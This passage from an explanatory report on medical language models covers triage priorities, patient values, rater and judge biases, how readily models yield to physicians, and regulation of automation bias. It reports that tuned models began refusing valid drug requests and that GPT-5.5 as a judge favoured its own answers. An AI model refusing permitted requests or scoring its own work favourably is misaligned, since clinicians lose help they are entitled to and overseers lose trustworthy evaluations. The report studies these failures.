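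This suggests that the service's failures came largely from its priorities, and that more medical knowledge would have fixed only some of them. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. But priorities can't be the whole explanation, because even at the same rate of false alarms, ChatGPT Health missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would predict. The researchers couldn't examine the service's hidden instructions, and the version in question is no longer available.

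Models also differed in how faithfully they followed a stated ratio:

| Model | Response to a stated cost ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models with little or no reasoning | Hardly changed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but less far than asked, especially at extreme ratios |

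This is a good argument against tuning a medical model to one fixed set of priorities. A remote clinic and a crowded city hospital can reasonably want different thresholds, and a capable model can adopt either when told. Training models to follow stated priorities accurately would be more useful, particularly for the small models that barely responded to them.

Tuning should also account for patients' own values. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort, and varied what the patient said she wanted, such as quality of life over length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

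Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time she stated them, but the recommendations moved by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. The paper reports this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, although its own index puts it at 13% to 27%. A small shift isn't necessarily wrong, because a preference may not change which treatment is best. It is more worrying that Gemini 3 Pro moved in the direction the patient's preference implied in only 62.5% of the relevant tests. This is a pilot study with two cases, one run of each, and scores that the models gave themselves, but it gives clinicians a reason to check whether a plan has changed when an assistant writes that it has considered the patient's wishes.

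Developers might try to avoid these choices by training models to match what most clinicians do. In *Large Language Models’ Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy*, Toal, Hill and colleagues compared eight models with 1,181 kidney specialists and trainees from 83 countries. A biopsy, which takes a sample of the kidney with a needle, can identify the disease but occasionally causes serious bleeding. The comparison used eleven questions about when to do a biopsy, with total scores from 0 to 44. Higher scores meant more willingness to biopsy.

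The clinicians' most common answers added up to 23. The models, tested between March and June 2024 and now obsolete, had totals ranging from 11 for MedLM to 34 for Claude 3. MedLM was Google's medical model, so medical tuning didn't bring it closer to specialists. Llama 2 and Microsoft Copilot had totals close to the clinicians' but gave the clinicians' most common answer to only two of the 11 questions, and even the best models matched it on only six.

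The specialists' majority answer is also a questionable training target. Their willingness to biopsy varied with their country, seniority and technical skill, and the models agreed with them least on questions where the specialists disagreed among themselves. A model trained to copy the majority would present one side of a real disagreement as the answer.

### How medical tuning could go wrong

Using clinicians instead of consumers as raters may not remove the reward for agreement, since physicians may also prefer replies that confirm their own diagnoses. The specialists recruited by Feng and colleagues rated answers to other people's questions, so they had no diagnoses of their own to confirm, but length still seems to have influenced their judgments of accuracy. Every system, including GPT-5.5, won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers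 may contain more correct information, but training on such ratings could also teach a model to be wordy. Having clinicians rate answers to closed cases would help, because they would know the final diagnosis and have no opinion of their own to defend.

Rubrics avoid some of this, but a language model usually does the scoring. Feng and colleagues had three models repeat the specialists' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings of the systems correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' (−0.20). The correlations were higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.47) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.27). A developer who trained a medical model against such a judge could end up training it to match the judge's preferences.

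Training a model to yield less can also make it harder to correct, as the journal cases showed. How much yielding is best depends on who is usually right when the physician and the model disagree. Suppose they disagree in 38 cases, the physician argues for her diagnosis each time, and the model responds at the rates measured in the journal cases. The table shows how many times the model would end up with the correct diagnosis:

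| Who is right at the start | GPT-4o | GPT-5, no reasoning | GPT-5, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in 24, physician in 14 | 15 | 25 | 26 |
| Physician in 24, model in 14 | 24 | 28 | 19 |

The model least likely to change its answer does best with the weaker physician and worst with the stronger one. Tuning that only makes a model hold to its answers would therefore help some clinicians and hurt others. It would be better to train the model to change its answer when a clinician offers a new finding or a sound argument, and to keep it when she only repeats her opinion. The training examples for this would have to include correct clinicians as often as mistaken ones. The 300 requests in the drug experiment were all illogical, which may be why the tuned models began to refuse valid requests.

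Narrow tuning can also damage a model's other abilities. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that a model can lose some of its general reasoning as it adapts to a specialty, which researchers call forgetting. The losses can be small. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper on MedGemma, reports only minor losses on general tests compared with Gemma 3 models of the same size. But general tests did not reveal the errors caused by warmth training or the extra refusals in the drug experiment, so developers would need to repeat the tests with a clinician's notes and arguments after every round of tuning.

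### What regulators ask

Current rules address automation bias through the product's design and don't require particular tuning. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some decision support as a medical device. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, describes which products are exempt from those rules. One condition is that health professionals can review the basis of each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The guidance is in effect but is not legally binding.

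Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

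Both sets of rules depend heavily on what the maker says a product is for, so they may not cover a general chatbot that a physician consults on her own phone. Awareness may also not be enough, since flawed advice misled the physicians in the planted-error trial even though they had been trained in AI.
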